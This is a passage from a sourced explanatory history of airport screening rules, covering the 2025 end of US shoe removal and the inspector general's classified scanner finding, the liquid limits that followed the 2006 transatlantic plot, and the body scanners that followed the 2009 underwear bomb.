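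Scanning shoes for explosives is difficult because shoes come in thousands of designs, contain foam, rubber, leather, glue, air pockets and sometimes steel, and must be scanned in a few seconds. American airports handle more than two million passengers a day. If a scanner wrongly raised the alarm for one passenger in a hundred, officers would have to search more than 20,000 pairs of harmless shoes daily. Making the scanner less sensitive would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss more dangerous shoes.

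### Countries that never made it general

The European Union never required all passengers to take off their shoes. Officers there usually ask passengers to do so when a detector sounds or when they have chosen someone for a closer check. Israel, which has faced more attacks on aviation than most countries, has relied heavily on questioning passengers and did not make everyone remove their shoes. Canada asked passengers flying to the United States to remove their shoes, but generally not others.

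No shoe bomb destroyed an airliner in any of these places between Reid's attempt and the American repeal in July 2025. This is some evidence that the rule was pointless, but less than its critics believe, because such attacks are so rare. Suppose that without a shoe rule, bombers would destroy one airliner every 20 years on average, at random intervals. A country with no rule would still have had about a 30 per cent chance of losing none in those 23 and a half years. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a record of no losses over that period excludes only rates higher than about one every eight years.

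A rough calculation suggests that the rule might be justified if it prevented one attack that would have killed 200 people about every 20 years. TSA screens about 900 million passengers a year. If 500 million of them had to take off their shoes and each lost half a minute, they would lose about four million hours, worth $125 million at $30 an hour. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at about $13 million, so preventing 200 deaths would be worth $2.6 billion, or about 20 times the yearly cost of the lost time.

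The half minute and the $30 are guesses, and the calculation leaves out the aircraft, the panic after an attack and the staff needed to keep the trays moving. It also assumes that a would-be shoe bomber gives up. If he hides the same bomb elsewhere and the checkpoint misses it, the rule saves nobody. Still, the calculation shows that the rule's break-even rate is well within the range consistent with other countries' safe record, so that record cannot show whether the rule is worthwhile.

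Reid and Badat both picked flights from Europe to the United States. If compulsory shoe removal at American checkpoints had been the main deterrent to shoe bombers, they could have avoided it by continuing to board in Europe. Later plotters did target American-bound flights from Europe, from London in 2006 and Amsterdam in 2009, but they turned to liquid explosives and then to a bomb in underwear. Something other than the American rule had probably made shoes unattractive. It may have been the partial checks in Europe, or simply that screeners everywhere had heard of Reid.

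### The repeal of July 2025

Pressure to end the rule came from passengers' complaints. In April 2025 Sean Duffy, the US transportation secretary, asked on social media what would make travel easier, and reported the next day that TSA was the number one complaint. Duffy did not oversee TSA, so he said he would raise it with Kristi Noem, the secretary of homeland security. President Trump had dismissed TSA's administrator, David Pekoske, in January, and Chapman noted that the post was still vacant in July.

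Some checkpoints stopped enforcing the rule before anyone announced its end. In early July, TSA officers received a memo instructing them to let people keep their shoes on at many airports from Sunday 6 July, with the rest to follow shortly. Gate Access, former TSA officer Caleb Harmon-Marshall's travel newsletter, first reported the change. Michigan Public's *Shoes off at the airport?* (2025) collected reports from travellers in Buffalo, Seattle and Washington who had gone through with their shoes on. One passenger at New York's LaGuardia wrote that an officer had yelled at them for starting to take their shoes off.

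Noem officially announced the end of the shoe-removal rule on the evening of 8 July at Reagan National Airport, outside Washington. TSA only had to revise its own manual, so the rule, which had taken almost five years to become a general requirement, ended within a few days.

She expected the change to "drastically decrease" waiting times, as quoted in Fox News' *Dem urges TSA to REVERSE 'shoes-on' policies*. She also said that better technology and several layers of screening had made the rule unnecessary. Officers could still ask passengers who needed extra screening to remove their shoes. She added that TSA was looking at the rules on liquids, coats and belts as well.

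The technology was mainly the body scanner, which most large airports had installed by then. Price said the scanners work from head to toe and do a great job of detecting explosives, though he warned that they would sometimes miss things. Harmon-Marshall went further, telling Michigan Public that TSA could detect anything harmful in a shoe while the passenger was wearing it.

Price also suspected that the department had considered what officers were finding. He said that most prohibited items turn up in pockets and bags, and hardly any around people's ankles. This is weak support for the repeal, because officers would be expected to find few items in shoes whether the rule was useless or working. Many of the items they find belong to travellers who forgot they had them, whereas someone hiding a bomb in a shoe would know it was there. For most of the period, passengers also knew that an officer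 would X-ray their shoes, which gave them a good reason not to hide anything there.

### The inspector general's warning

Joseph Cuffari, the inspector general of DHS, audits the department from within but has some legal independence from its leaders. His investigators ran "red team" tests at TSA checkpoints, trying to carry simulated weapons and explosives past officers who did not know about the test. On 26 August 2025, seven weeks after Noem's announcement, he sent her a seven-day letter, which inspectors general reserve for urgent problems. The letter said the tests had produced a significant finding that needed swift action, according to Senator Tammy Duckworth's office in *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem's Reckless 'Shoes On' Airport Screening Policy*.

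The finding is secret. The public knows of it mostly from a Wall Street Journal story of 27 February 2026, which other outlets have repeated with growing confidence. As quoted by Raw Story, the Journal wrote that "some" of TSA's full-body scanners had the problem. The Daily Beast's *ICE Barbie Hid Report That Exposed Her Own Dangerous Blunder* changed this to "most", and IBTimes UK wrote "many". "Some" is the safest reading, but the difference matters because a fault in a few old machines calls for replacing them, while a fault in most of the fleet undermines the reason Noem gave for the repeal.

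DHS classified the finding as Top Secret on 18 September 2025 and limited it to 13 people whom Noem had chosen, according to letters described in CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. The list included three members of Congress, two people who worked for the inspector general, seven from DHS and one from the president's executive office, but none of TSA's leaders. Anyone who wanted to share the finding further needed Noem's written permission.

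There is a reasonable case for keeping such a finding from the public, since attackers could adapt their plans to what each machine misses. That reasoning does not apply to TSA, which runs the machines and would have to make any repair. Cuffari asked the department several times to lift the restriction. In February 2026 he wrote that his office had been unable to discuss the substance of the project with TSA since the restriction began.

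He issued his final report on 1 November 2025 without receiving the department's technical comments on the draft. The department had 90 days, until 30 January 2026, to state whether it agreed with the findings and what it would do about them. It missed the deadline and did not answer letters from his office in December, February and March, so the recommendations remained officially "open and unresolved".

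TSA has been slow to respond to covert tests before. A 2019 government audit cited by Rahmanan found that, as of September 2018, the agency had not formally resolved nine weaknesses exposed by undercover testing. Those delays were unrelated to Noem or to shoes, but in the shoe case the department had also stopped auditors from talking to TSA.

The Journal's story made the dispute public. The same day, Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, called for Noem to resign or face impeachment and asked for Cuffari to brief the committee (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Kristi Noem Endangering Nation's Aviation Security*, 2026). Chuck Grassley, a Republican, also raised concerns at a Senate hearing on 3 March. Though he otherwise praised the department, he asked Noem why it had not responded to the report and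 was worried that Cuffari could not speak to some committees. Noem denied that anyone had stopped Cuffari (Axios, *Republicans grill Noem over her management of DHS*, 2026).

Noem's denial is hard to reconcile with Cuffari's letters, which CBS News obtained. He wrote that the restriction had prevented his office from discussing the substance of the audit with lawmakers outside a small approved group. Perhaps Noem meant that no one had forbidden him to appear before a committee, but appearing would accomplish little if he was not allowed to describe what he found.

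Cuffari and the department were also quarrelling over other work. *DHS GC Percival Letter*, by the Democratic senator Peters (2026), includes a letter of 2 March in which Cuffari told congressional committees that DHS had "systematically obstructed" his office. The attached list has eleven cases in which the department had refused his staff access to records or secret programmes, but the shoe audit is not one of them. The department's general counsel had suggested that the inspector general was going on fishing expeditions, which Cuffari called far-fetched. These disputes do not show who was right about shoes, but they make a simple misunderstanding less likely.

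### What the department says in reply

DHS and TSA called the reports about the audit misleading. According to IBTimes UK, their spokespeople said TSA had already taken all the recommended steps, and the decision to end the rule was based on careful risk assessments, some of them from earlier administrations. They also cited more than 1,000 red-team tests as evidence that the change had not made airports less safe. The White House said security was stronger than before.

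To show that the repeal did no harm, the department would need to report how often officers caught test items hidden in shoes before and after July 2025. The number of tests means little without those results, and tests with items hidden in bags are irrelevant. The department may have good figures that it cannot publish, but it could show them to its inspector general, who has the clearance to read them.

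Noem also told Congress under oath that the department had implemented all of the recommendations. On 4 March 2026 Cuffari wrote to Ha Nguyen McNeill, the official then running TSA, that neither DHS nor TSA had given him any written or oral evidence of this. He asked her for documents on each recommendation. TSA may have made repairs without telling him, but an audit is meant to let someone outside the agency verify them, and he said he had no evidence with which to do so.

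McNeill testified that she had read the final report in November 2025 and agreed with its findings and recommendations, according to the letter that Senator Tammy Duckworth's office published. That seems inconsistent with a list of 13 people that left out TSA's leadership. The restriction may have covered only the most sensitive finding, and she may have read a version of the report without it. If she read the full report and agreed with it, it is harder to explain why TSA had not sent a formal reply months later.

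Cuffari has the strongest evidence on the machines because his investigators tested them at working checkpoints, whereas Price and Harmon-Marshall were describing what scanners can do in general. They could be right that a good modern scanner images a person from head to toe, even if some of the machines in use do not screen shoes well. But because the figures are classified, nobody outside the government can tell how often a real bomb would get through, or how much better officers did when they viewed the same shoes on an X-ray screen.

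The weakness also existed before the repeal. If a scanner cannot inspect shoes now, it could not inspect them in 2024, when children, older people and PreCheck members already kept theirs on. For everyone else, shoe removal had made up for the scanner's limits. Noem ended the requirement on the grounds that the scanners no longer had those limits, and the dispute is about whether anyone had checked that first.

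### Calls to restore the rule

Trump announced on 5 March 2026 that he was removing Noem, and Markwayne Mullin replaced her later that month. On 3 April Duckworth, the senior Democrat on the Senate's aviation subcommittee, wrote to McNeill demanding that TSA bring back shoe removal until it had fixed the problems and the inspector general had tested the fixes. Her letter was the first direct call from a member of Congress to reverse the policy, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its "shoes-on" policy*.

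Parts of Duckworth's letter go further than her evidence. She wrote that Noem had "likely" acted without meaningful consultation with TSA, which is a guess, and the department says the opposite. She also presented the claim that Noem had "inadvertently created a new security vulnerability" as Cuffari's conclusion, although the words appear to be the Journal's. Her main argument does not depend on either point. The government had removed a safeguard, its auditor had urgently warned of a gap, and seven months later it had not told him what it would do.

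Restoring the rule would add work at checkpoints, and 2026 was a bad year to do that. David Cummins, Trump's nominee to run TSA, told a Senate hearing on 16 July that the agency had lost about 1,300 officers during the government shutdown of autumn 2025 and more than 1,100 in another from February to May 2026. He also said that TSA did not have to choose between a secure checkpoint and a pleasant one. The senators pressed him on morale, private screeners and new technology, but the airport executives' association's summary of the hearing, *Hearing Report* (AAAE, 2026), does not mention shoes.

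Schneier still thinks shoe removal does not make anyone safer, as he told Rahmanan in November 2026, while Price still thinks screening deters attackers. As of early December 2026, there is no sign that TSA has brought the rule back or that Cuffari has been able to close his recommendations.

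## Liquid limits after the transatlantic plot of 2006

The TSA first limited liquids in August 2006, the same month it made shoe removal compulsory. Nearly twelve years earlier, a liquid explosive had killed a passenger on an airliner, and the man who planted it was preparing to bomb a dozen more aircraft. American regulators responded in 1995 by banning liquids in hand luggage on flights over the Pacific, but the ban did not last.

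### Flight 434 and the Bojinka plot

Ramzi Yousef bombed the World Trade Center in New York in February 1993 and fled the country. In 1994 he moved to Manila under a false name, and by September he had a plan to bomb twelve American airliners on routes in Southeast Asia. Walker, Winter and Cabranes (2003) recount in their judgment on his appeal, *United States of America, Appellee, v. Ramzi Ahmed Yousef*, that he needed only five men. Each would board an airliner, assemble a bomb during the flight and get off at the first stop, leaving a timer to set it off on the next leg. The aircraft could carry up to 280 people each, so the plan threatened as many as 3,360 lives.

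On 11 December 1994 Yousef tested a small bomb on Philippine Airlines Flight 434 from Manila to Japan. He got off when it stopped at Cebu. Two hours after the plane took off again, the bomb exploded, killing a Japanese passenger and injuring others, but the crew landed in Okinawa. Bag matching, one of the main responses to the Lockerbie bombing, covered only checked luggage, and Yousef had carried his bomb into the cabin.

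Police discovered the larger plot by luck. On 6 January 1995, about two weeks before the planned attacks, Yousef and an accomplice, Abdul Hakim Murad, accidentally started a fire while burning chemicals in their Manila flat. Police searched the flat and found bomb parts and a laptop containing the plan. They caught Murad that night. Yousef escaped to Pakistan, where the authorities captured him a month later. An American jury convicted both men in 1996.

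Three days after Murad's arrest, the FAA banned hand-carried liquids and aerosols on American airliners crossing the Pacific, according to The Philippine Star's *First plot to blow up US airlines foiled by Manila accident* (2006). TSA would impose much the same measure on the whole United States in 2006. The authorities later eased the restrictions that followed the plot, according to the same newspaper's *4-hour check-in imposed at NAIA* (2006).

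The 2006 plot led to a lasting rule and Yousef's did not, probably because of what happened in between. After September 2001 the United States had an agency whose main job was screening passengers, and a public that was used to new rules at airports. The 2006 plotters also meant to die with their victims, so checking what passengers had left behind could not stop them. The size of the threat does not explain the difference. Yousef had more targets than the 2006 plotters, and he had already killed someone with his bomb, which showed that it worked. He was also still at large when the FAA imposed its ban, whereas British police were already arresting the 2006 group when TSA imposed its own.

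TSA dates the rule from the 2006 plot. Blogger Bob (2010), writing on TSA's blog, listed both cases as notable incidents involving liquid explosives but called only the 2006 plot the catalyst for the agency's restrictions. Earlier in 2006, TSA had included liquids in its officers' training on home-made bombs. The Chertoff Group, a consultancy that employs several former officials, says in *Twenty Years Later* that the government had long seen liquid explosives as a theoretical risk, even though one had already killed a passenger.

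### The arrests of August 2006

The 2006 plotters were a group of young British men directed by Rashid Rauf, a militant in Pakistan whom intelligence officials linked to al-Qaeda. Abdulla Ahmed Ali led the group in London, and Assad Sarwar was its bomb-maker. According to the prosecution, they planned to disguise a home-made liquid explosive as soft drinks, carry it onto seven flights from Heathrow to American and Canadian cities, and set it off over the Atlantic. The British authorities estimated that around 2,000 passengers would have died.

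The police and MI5, the domestic intelligence service, were watching the plotters and had bugged a house. The plotters suspected they were being watched. The Los Angeles Times' *Three Britons convicted of plot to blow up planes* describes their e-mails with Rauf, in which "bus service" meant the airline and "skin infection" meant police surveillance. On 25 July Rauf told them to hurry up. In their last exchange before the arrests, Rauf asked in early August how bad the "skin infection" was, and Sarwar answered a few days later that things were going well.

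British and American officials disagreed about when to make arrests, as the British wanted to collect more evidence first. Some in Britain were angry afterwards because they believed the Americans had rushed Pakistan into arresting Rauf, which forced the arrest of the others before the police were ready. Michael Chertoff, then the US secretary of homeland security, later said it had been very stressful to weigh the danger of moving too quickly against the danger of moving too slowly. The police detained about two dozen people in the raids that began on the night of 9 August.

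Checkpoints played no part in stopping the plot, and they might well have failed to stop it if the police had not. A year later, American officials told ABC News that without the tip to the British authorities, the men could probably have smuggled the bomb components on board. Schneier quotes the report in *Details on the UK Liquid Terrorist Plot*.

### How close the plotters were

Officials said the attack was days away. *Ahmed Ali & Ors, R. v* (Thomas, 2011), the Court of Appeal's judgment on the case, sets out the prosecution's evidence for this. The group had gathered enough material for 20 bombs, and Ali had chosen the seven flights by 8 August. He and others had recorded suicide videos. They still had to finish preparing the explosive, buy tickets and assemble the bombs.

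Prosecutors could not show that the plotters had made a viable bomb, according to WBUR's *UK Court Convicts 3 Of Plot To Blow Up Airliners* (2009). Government scientists who built copies of the planned bombs produced powerful explosions, but there was no evidence that the group had mastered the technique.

Ali, Sarwar and Tanvir Hussain, Ali's deputy, said they had only planned a stunt, an explosion at a symbolic place such as Parliament or an airport terminal that would kill few people or none. In September 2008, after a trial of more than five months, a jury convicted the three of conspiracy to murder but could not agree on whether they had meant to attack aircraft. A second jury convicted them of conspiring to attack aircraft in September 2009. It had seen the e-mails with Rauf, which the first jury had not seen because British courts do not admit intercepted messages. The authorities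 had since obtained the originals from internet companies in the United States. The judge called the plot "the most grave and wicked conspiracy ever proven within this jurisdiction", as The Independent reported, and told Ali he would serve at least 40 years.

Over four trials, juries convicted eight men of conspiracy to murder and two of lesser offences. Only the three leaders were convicted on a charge that specified aircraft. Prosecutors had named four other men as the suicide bombers. The second jury acquitted three of them on the aircraft charge and could not reach a verdict on the fourth, although all four received life sentences for conspiracy to murder. The courts therefore established that the leaders intended to destroy airliners, but not who would carry the bombs on board.

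Many chemists doubted that the plot could have worked. On the day the news broke, Chertoff said that the men might have planned to mix liquids in flight, and most chemists who commented over the following year thought that was unrealistic. They were probably right, but prosecutors described a different plan in court, in which the men would have prepared the explosive at home and only had to assemble the bombs on the aircraft.

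The bombs' unreliability is a better reason for doubt. According to The Chertoff Group, the mixture worked only about one time in three when American laboratories tested it. But the plan involved seven aircraft, and if each bomb had a one-in-three chance of exploding, the chance of at least one explosion was about 94 per cent. Amateurs would presumably have done worse than a laboratory, but even at one in twenty the chance would have been about 30 per cent. These figures assume that the bombs would have failed independently, though one mistake by Sarwar might have spoiled all of them. An explosion also does not always bring down an aircraft, as Flight 434 showed. Still, even if the critics are right that any one bomb would probably have failed, the government could be right that the plot was very dangerous.

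### From a total ban to 100 ml in seven weeks

Late on 9 August, TSA officials telephoned the heads of airlines and airports to tell them that passengers could no longer take liquids through checkpoints. By 2 a.m. the instructions had reached the officers who would enforce them, and the ban began at 4 a.m. It covered nearly all liquids, gels and aerosols, including toothpaste and shampoo. Staff put waste bins at every checkpoint and made their own signs, some at all-night copy shops.

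The Chertoff Group writes that every scheduled flight in the United States still took off that day. In Europe, airlines grounded hundreds of aircraft, and Britain briefly banned all hand luggage.

TSA banned harmless liquids because its officers could not tell them apart from dangerous ones. On 10 August, Chertoff's deputy, Michael Jackson, told reporters that no detector for liquid explosives was ready for mass deployment. *Liquid Explosives in Foiled UK Plot Expose Gaps in Security* (Goldsmith and Chakravarty, 2006) reported his remarks the next day. Goldsmith and Chakravarty also spoke to Doug Laird, a security consultant, who recalled that Tokyo had temporarily banned liquids in the 1990s and thought a ban would not solve the problem. He wanted CT scanners for hand luggage, machines that could test the contents of a bottle, and body scanners. TSA took many years to buy all three.

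The ban quickly reached other countries through their flights to the United States. In Manila, where Yousef had made his bombs, security officials followed the TSA's advice for American-bound flights and told travellers to arrive four hours early. They exempted baby milk and medicines, subject to inspection. Within a week they again let passengers buy liquids from the airport's duty-free shops, except those flying to the United States.

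A total ban was hard to sustain because passengers who could not carry a wash bag on board checked in their luggage instead. The extra suitcases filled airports' baggage systems to capacity. They also had to be screened, so the ban moved part of the work from the checkpoint scanners to the machines that screen checked bags.

TSA had started looking for a compromise at once. Tests began on the morning of 10 August to find out whether a small enough amount of any liquid would pose little risk. Several American agencies, the national laboratories and other governments took part. According to Fortune (2025), the FBI and other laboratories found that the small amounts fitting into a quart-size bag could not blow up an airliner.

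On 26 September TSA announced a rule it called 3-1-1. Each container could hold about three ounces, the containers had to fit into one clear quart-size bag, and each passenger could have one bag. Britain, Canada and the European Union introduced a metric version with a limit of 100 ml per container. By February 2008 more than 80 countries had adopted the policy.

Three American fluid ounces are about 89 ml, slightly less than the metric limit of 100 ml, and TSA now gives its own limit as 3.4 ounces, or 100 ml. If regulators could round the limit up by an eighth for convenience, it probably does not mark a sharp boundary between safe and dangerous amounts. More likely, the tests gave a range, and governments chose an easily remembered figure within it.

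### Hawley's defence of the limit

Kip Hawley, who ran TSA at the time, gave the fullest public explanation of the rule in February 2008, after Jon Stokes, a co-founder of the technology site Ars Technica, asked why it made sense. In *More on the Liquid Rules*, posted on TSA's blog, Hawley wrote that the agency was managing risk and did not expect to detect everything every time. It wanted to make a successful attack so complicated that an intelligent enemy would decide the odds were too poor.

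The limit on container size was central to the liquid rules. Hawley argued that a small container weakens an explosion and may prevent one altogether. He said that to compensate, a bomber would have to prepare the explosive more precisely and add other parts, which officers would be more likely to notice.

The plastic bag let an officer see at a glance how much liquid a passenger was carrying, without measuring each bottle. It also concentrated the fumes that liquid explosives give off, even through closed bottles, for TSA's vapour detectors. Taking the liquids out of the hand luggage reduced clutter and made the X-ray image easier to read.

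Finally, he argued that terrorist groups prefer to have an expert build the bomb and someone else carry it. Richard Reid could not light even a finished bomb. If the rule forced attackers to do difficult work after the checkpoint, the expert would have to come to the airport, and the authorities find experts easier to identify than couriers with no record. In recent tests, a national laboratory with the best scientists and equipment had needed several tries to get a mixture to ignite.

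This theory is coherent. The rule can help without making an attack impossible, because an attacker who expects to fail may give up or take longer, which gives the police more time to find him. The theory also suggests judging the rule by how much trouble it adds for the attacker compared with everyone else. But Hawley offered little that would let anyone outside the government measure the trouble it adds for the attacker.

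### Could passengers pool their bottles?

Stokes and many others had asked what would stop a group of passengers, each allowed several small bottles, from combining the liquids after the checkpoint. Hawley called this question "the tough one" and warned that parts of the answer were classified.

He then listed the points above, along with TSA's other layers of security, such as dogs, undercover officers and staff who watch passengers' behaviour. In many of the 200 comments, readers objected that his best evidence concerned the difficulty of making an explosive in an airport or on an aircraft. They wrote that TSA did not need a rule against this if it was nearly impossible, and that if the danger was instead an explosive made at home, combining several bottles of it did not seem very complicated.

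A TSA employee called Chance replied that terrorists prefer simple methods, that liquid explosives are not simple, and that the rule made them even less simple. The first two points are reasonable, but readers were disputing the third. The laboratories' finding, at least as Fortune reports it, does not settle the dispute either, because it concerned the amount that fits into one bag and the objection is about several bags.

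Hawley could have emphasised more that pooling takes more people. Suppose that each member of a plot has a one-in-ten chance of giving it away. A lone bomber would then stay hidden 90 per cent of the time, but a group of five only 59 per cent. The authorities uncovered the 2006 plot by watching its members. However, that group already had at least ten people, so needing a few more would not have been a great obstacle to an organisation of that kind. It would have mattered more to a lone attacker or a pair.

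The rule had other gaps. Travellers could take larger amounts of medical liquids, and Schneier reported that an officer had let him through with a large bottle whose contents did not match its label. Hawley answered this sort of criticism by saying that officers could check such bottles with test strips and hand-held detectors. Those checks depend on officers choosing to make them, which by Schneier's account they did not always do.

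Several readers also asked why officers threw surrendered bottles into an open bin beside the queue if the bottles might be bombs. The officers were surely right to treat them as harmless, since nearly everyone who forgets the rule is an ordinary traveller. But they would have thrown a bottle of explosive into the same bin as a bottle of shampoo, so TSA enforced the limit without finding out whether it had ever caught an attacker.

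Much of the case for the rule therefore rests on tests that the public cannot examine. The government has disclosed that the tests took place, roughly how often the mixture worked, and that small amounts seemed safe. In 2007 it released a video of an explosion at Sandia National Laboratories, without showing how much liquid the scientists had used or how they had prepared it. It has not published the results that led to the 100 ml limit, the performance of its vapour detectors or the rest of Hawley's answer about pooling. It has good reason to withhold these details, because they would help a bomber. Other governments took part in the tests and accepted the result, which is some reassurance, though they also had a strong interest in agreeing on a single rule.

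Schneier's main objection would stand even if all the secret tests supported TSA. He had told Hawley in an interview that TSA was "playing a game you can't win", because attackers look at what officers confiscate and design the next plot around it. Hawley partly agreed, writing that fixating on one threat risks opening up another and that TSA needed measures against unknown plots as well as known ones. The next bomber to attack a flight to the United States, in December 2009, carried his explosive in his underwear, and a limit on bottles could not have stopped him.

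### Missed dates

Hawley intended the limit to be temporary. In his 2008 post he said TSA was working on a technological solution and told readers to "think early 2009". The limit still applied at American checkpoints in 2026.

European governments also missed their deadlines. Under EU law, the restrictions were due to end in April 2013, by which time airports were supposed to have machines that could screen liquids. The European Commission dropped that deadline when it became clear that airports would not be ready, and from January 2014 required them to screen only certain liquids, such as transfer passengers' duty-free purchases. In 2019 the British government told major airports to install CT scanners, which would let passengers carry larger bottles, by December 2022. It then moved the deadline to June 2024, and later gave several airports more time.

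Some airports installed CT scanners early and dropped the 100 ml limit. In June 2024 Britain restored the limit at six smaller airports that had lifted it, and from 1 September the European Commission restored it at EU airports whose CT scanners had been exempt. The Commission described this as a precaution because of a technical problem, not a response to a new threat. Passengers could still leave liquids in their bags, but only in containers of up to 100 ml.

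The Commission had approved these machines for large bottles but then lost confidence in them, so it restored the old rule until it was sure of them. This annoyed passengers and the airports that had bought scanners early. A year later, when TSA's inspector general warned that some scanners had a problem, TSA kept its relaxed rule on shoes. The European decision was more cautious, and it was possible partly because the Commission was willing to say publicly that the equipment had a fault.

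In July 2025 the Commission approved a scanner for containers of up to two litres. The approval covered particular equipment, so what passengers could carry came to depend on which machines their airport had bought and whether it had upgraded them.

### Two litres in Europe

By mid-2026 most big British airports had dropped the 100 ml limit. Baker, in *The UK's airport liquid rules for 2026*, lists Heathrow, Gatwick, Edinburgh, Birmingham, Bristol and both Belfast airports among those that let passengers take any number of bottles of up to two litres each. Luton and Manchester still enforced the 100 ml limit, although passengers there no longer had to take the bottles out of their luggage or put them in a plastic bag.

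Zurich raised its limit to two litres on 26 June 2026 for passengers starting their journey there, after installing CT scanners in all 26 screening lanes (Adams, 2026, *Zurich Airport Raises Liquid Limit to 2 Litres from June 26*). Shannon, in Ireland, followed on 7 September. It had installed its first CT scanners in 2021 but had to upgrade them before making the change (Flynn, 2026, *Hand luggage rules and 100ml liquid limit lifted at Shannon*). In mid-September, *An diesem Flughafen fällt die 100-Milliliter-Regel fürs Handgepäck ganz weg* (ntv, 2026) reported that Munich would soon drop the 100-millilitre limit at all its checkpoints.

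Many other European airports still had the old rule in August 2026, according to Su (2026), in *Valiz hazırlarken dikkat! Uçak yolculuğunda 100 ml kuralı değişiyor*. A traveller can therefore fly out with a large bottle of sun cream but have to give it up on the way home. Passengers no longer face the same limit almost everywhere, as they did under the uniform rule that Hawley was proud of.

The new limit also makes security depend on whether the scanner detects an explosive. The 100 ml limit was meant to make even an undetected explosive too small to destroy an aircraft. A two-litre bottle holds 20 times as much, and a passenger at most of the British airports can bring several, so the consequences of missing an explosive could be much worse.

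That may still be a good exchange. A scanner checks every liquid in the bag, including any that a dishonest passenger would have left out of the plastic bag, and pooling small bottles gives attackers no advantage if the machine can recognise what is in them. But regulators keep the detection rates secret, and the 2024 reversal shows that they can be wrong about a machine they have already approved. The scanners also raise many false alarms. Baker found that officers at some airports were searching more bags by hand because ordinary bottles and foods had set the machines off.

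### Water bottles for some Americans

In July 2025, days after she ended the shoe rule in the United States, Kristi Noem suggested that the size of liquids "may be the next big announcement". John Pistole, a former head of TSA, told CBS News that the agency had been exploring the question for years. But experts who spoke to Sachs, a travel journalist, did not think TSA was ready to allow full water bottles nationwide.

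Noem left office without making that announcement. In September 2026 officials described a much smaller change that would let PreCheck members bring full bottles of water through some checkpoints. CBS News' *Some TSA PreCheck travelers may be able to bring full water bottles* (2026) reported the plan and noted that TSA was not prepared to lift all its liquid restrictions. The 3.4-ounce limit would stay for all other liquids.

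The plan depends on scanners that can distinguish water from other liquids. These exist, but TSA reportedly lacks the money to install them nationwide, even in PreCheck lanes alone, according to FOX 29's *TSA may allow full water bottles through airport security for some travelers* (2026). So the change would begin at selected airports, which officials had not named.

TSA is being more cautious than Heathrow or Zurich, since it would relax the rule only for passengers whose records it has checked, and only for one liquid. The reported obstacle to going further is money, so the difference probably reflects budgets more than views about how dangerous liquids are. To lift the ban, the government has to buy machines. Imposing it took only a few hours because it required little more than telephone calls and waste bins, and passengers bore most of the cost.

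ABC7's *TSA considering allowing some travelers to bring water bottles through security* (2026) described the proposed change as part of a plan for new PreCheck lanes with facial recognition and 3D scanners. TSA expected the lanes to take about a year to introduce. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have announced which airports will get them first. Other passengers in the United States still have to empty their water bottles before the checkpoint, as they have since 2006.

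## Body scanners after the underwear bomb of 2009

On Christmas Day 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner near Detroit with a bomb hidden in his underwear. Congress and TSA had known for at least five years that metal detectors could not find such a bomb, and TSA already planned to buy 878 body scanners. Within three months TSA had raised the number to 1,800, but by 2013 it had gone back to 878.

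### Two Russian airliners in 2004

On the night of 24 August 2004, two women from Grozny in Chechnya blew up two airliners that had taken off from Moscow's Domodedovo airport, killing all 90 people on board. A police captain had stopped the women at the airport but let them go without searching them, and a court later convicted him of negligence. An airline clerk took a bribe of about €25 to let one of them board without the right papers.

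Better machines might not have helped at an airport where staff let people skip the checks, but the bombings drew attention to a weakness at American checkpoints. Apart from test equipment at six airports, TSA had no machine that could detect a non-metallic explosive on a passenger's body, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Airport Patdown Procedures Modified*. The 9/11 Commission had asked for better explosives screening only weeks before the bombings.

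TSA took 23 days to respond. Its *Increased Screening for Explosives Begins at U.S. Airports* (2004) announced that all passengers would have to remove coats and jackets for X-ray, and that officers could pat down passengers in secondary screening based on how they looked. Officers would also test more of those passengers for traces of explosives. In December, after hundreds of people had complained, TSA introduced a softer pat-down that let passengers lower their arms during the search. The rule on coats was still in force in July 2025.

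### Machines that broke down

TSA also hurried the new explosives trace portal, commonly called a puffer, into service. It blew air at passengers to shake particles loose from their skin and clothing, then analysed the particles. It suited the threat well because it responded to the explosive itself. TSA bought 207 puffers and, from July 2005, installed 101 at 36 airports.

Tests in 2004 and 2005 had suggested that earlier models were unreliable, and TSA installed the final models without testing them in working airports. Officials told GAO they had wanted to respond quickly to the threat of suicide bombers after the Russian attacks. The manufacturers had also supplied different configurations for the airport trials from those that had passed in the laboratory. They needed more than six months to recreate the versions that had passed, and during that time TSA decided to give one manufacturer,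 General Electric, a contract without competition.

TSA required each puffer to run for at least 1,460 hours between serious breakdowns. From January to May 2006, General Electric's machines averaged 559 hours, partly because of dirt and humidity. They were available 98 per cent of the time, just short of the target, but repairs and replacement filters cost more than TSA had expected. TSA stopped installing them in June 2006, and only nine remained in airports at the end of 2009. According to GAO, TSA never showed that the puffers had made checkpoints more secure.

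TSA then concentrated on body scanners. These were more reliable, but they gave up the puffer's main advantage, since they cannot identify explosives.

In August 2009 al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen used a bomb hidden on the body against Prince Muhammad bin Nayef, who ran Saudi Arabia's counter-terrorism operations. Abdullah al-Asiri, a member of the group, got a meeting with the prince by pretending he wanted to surrender. The bomb killed al-Asiri and slightly injured the prince. American officials believe that al-Asiri's brother Ibrahim built that bomb and the one Abdulmutallab carried four months later. John Brennan, President Obama's counter-terrorism adviser, discussed the attack with the prince in Saudi Arabia and later said nothing had indicated that the group would try the same thing on an aircraft.

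### The attempt on Flight 253

Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian who had trained in Yemen, flew from Lagos to Amsterdam and boarded Northwest Airlines Flight 253 to Detroit. He tried to set off his bomb as the plane was coming in to land. It did not explode, but it started a fire that burned him severely. Passengers and crew put out the flames and held him down. He later pleaded guilty (Yamat, 2026, *Nearly 25 years after 9/11, here’s how terrorist attacks transformed airport security*), and a judge sentenced him to life in prison in 2012.

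Schiphol, Amsterdam's airport, owned body scanners but did not use them for flights to the United States. The Dutch interior minister said the Americans had objected to them on privacy grounds. Within a week of the attempt, the Dutch government announced it would scan passengers on these flights.

Janet Napolitano, the US secretary of homeland security, said two days after the attempt that the "system worked", but retracted the statement the next day. CBS News pointed out that the Senate Intelligence Committee later concluded the opposite of her original statement. Feinstein and Bond, the committee's leaders, said the attack had failed only because the bomb did not explode. Bond added that the country could not depend on "dumb luck, incompetent terrorists and alert citizens", according to Government Executive's *Senate probe finds 14 failures in Christmas bomb attempt* (2010). Similar luck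 had saved Flight 63 from Richard Reid eight years earlier.

### Why he was on no watchlist

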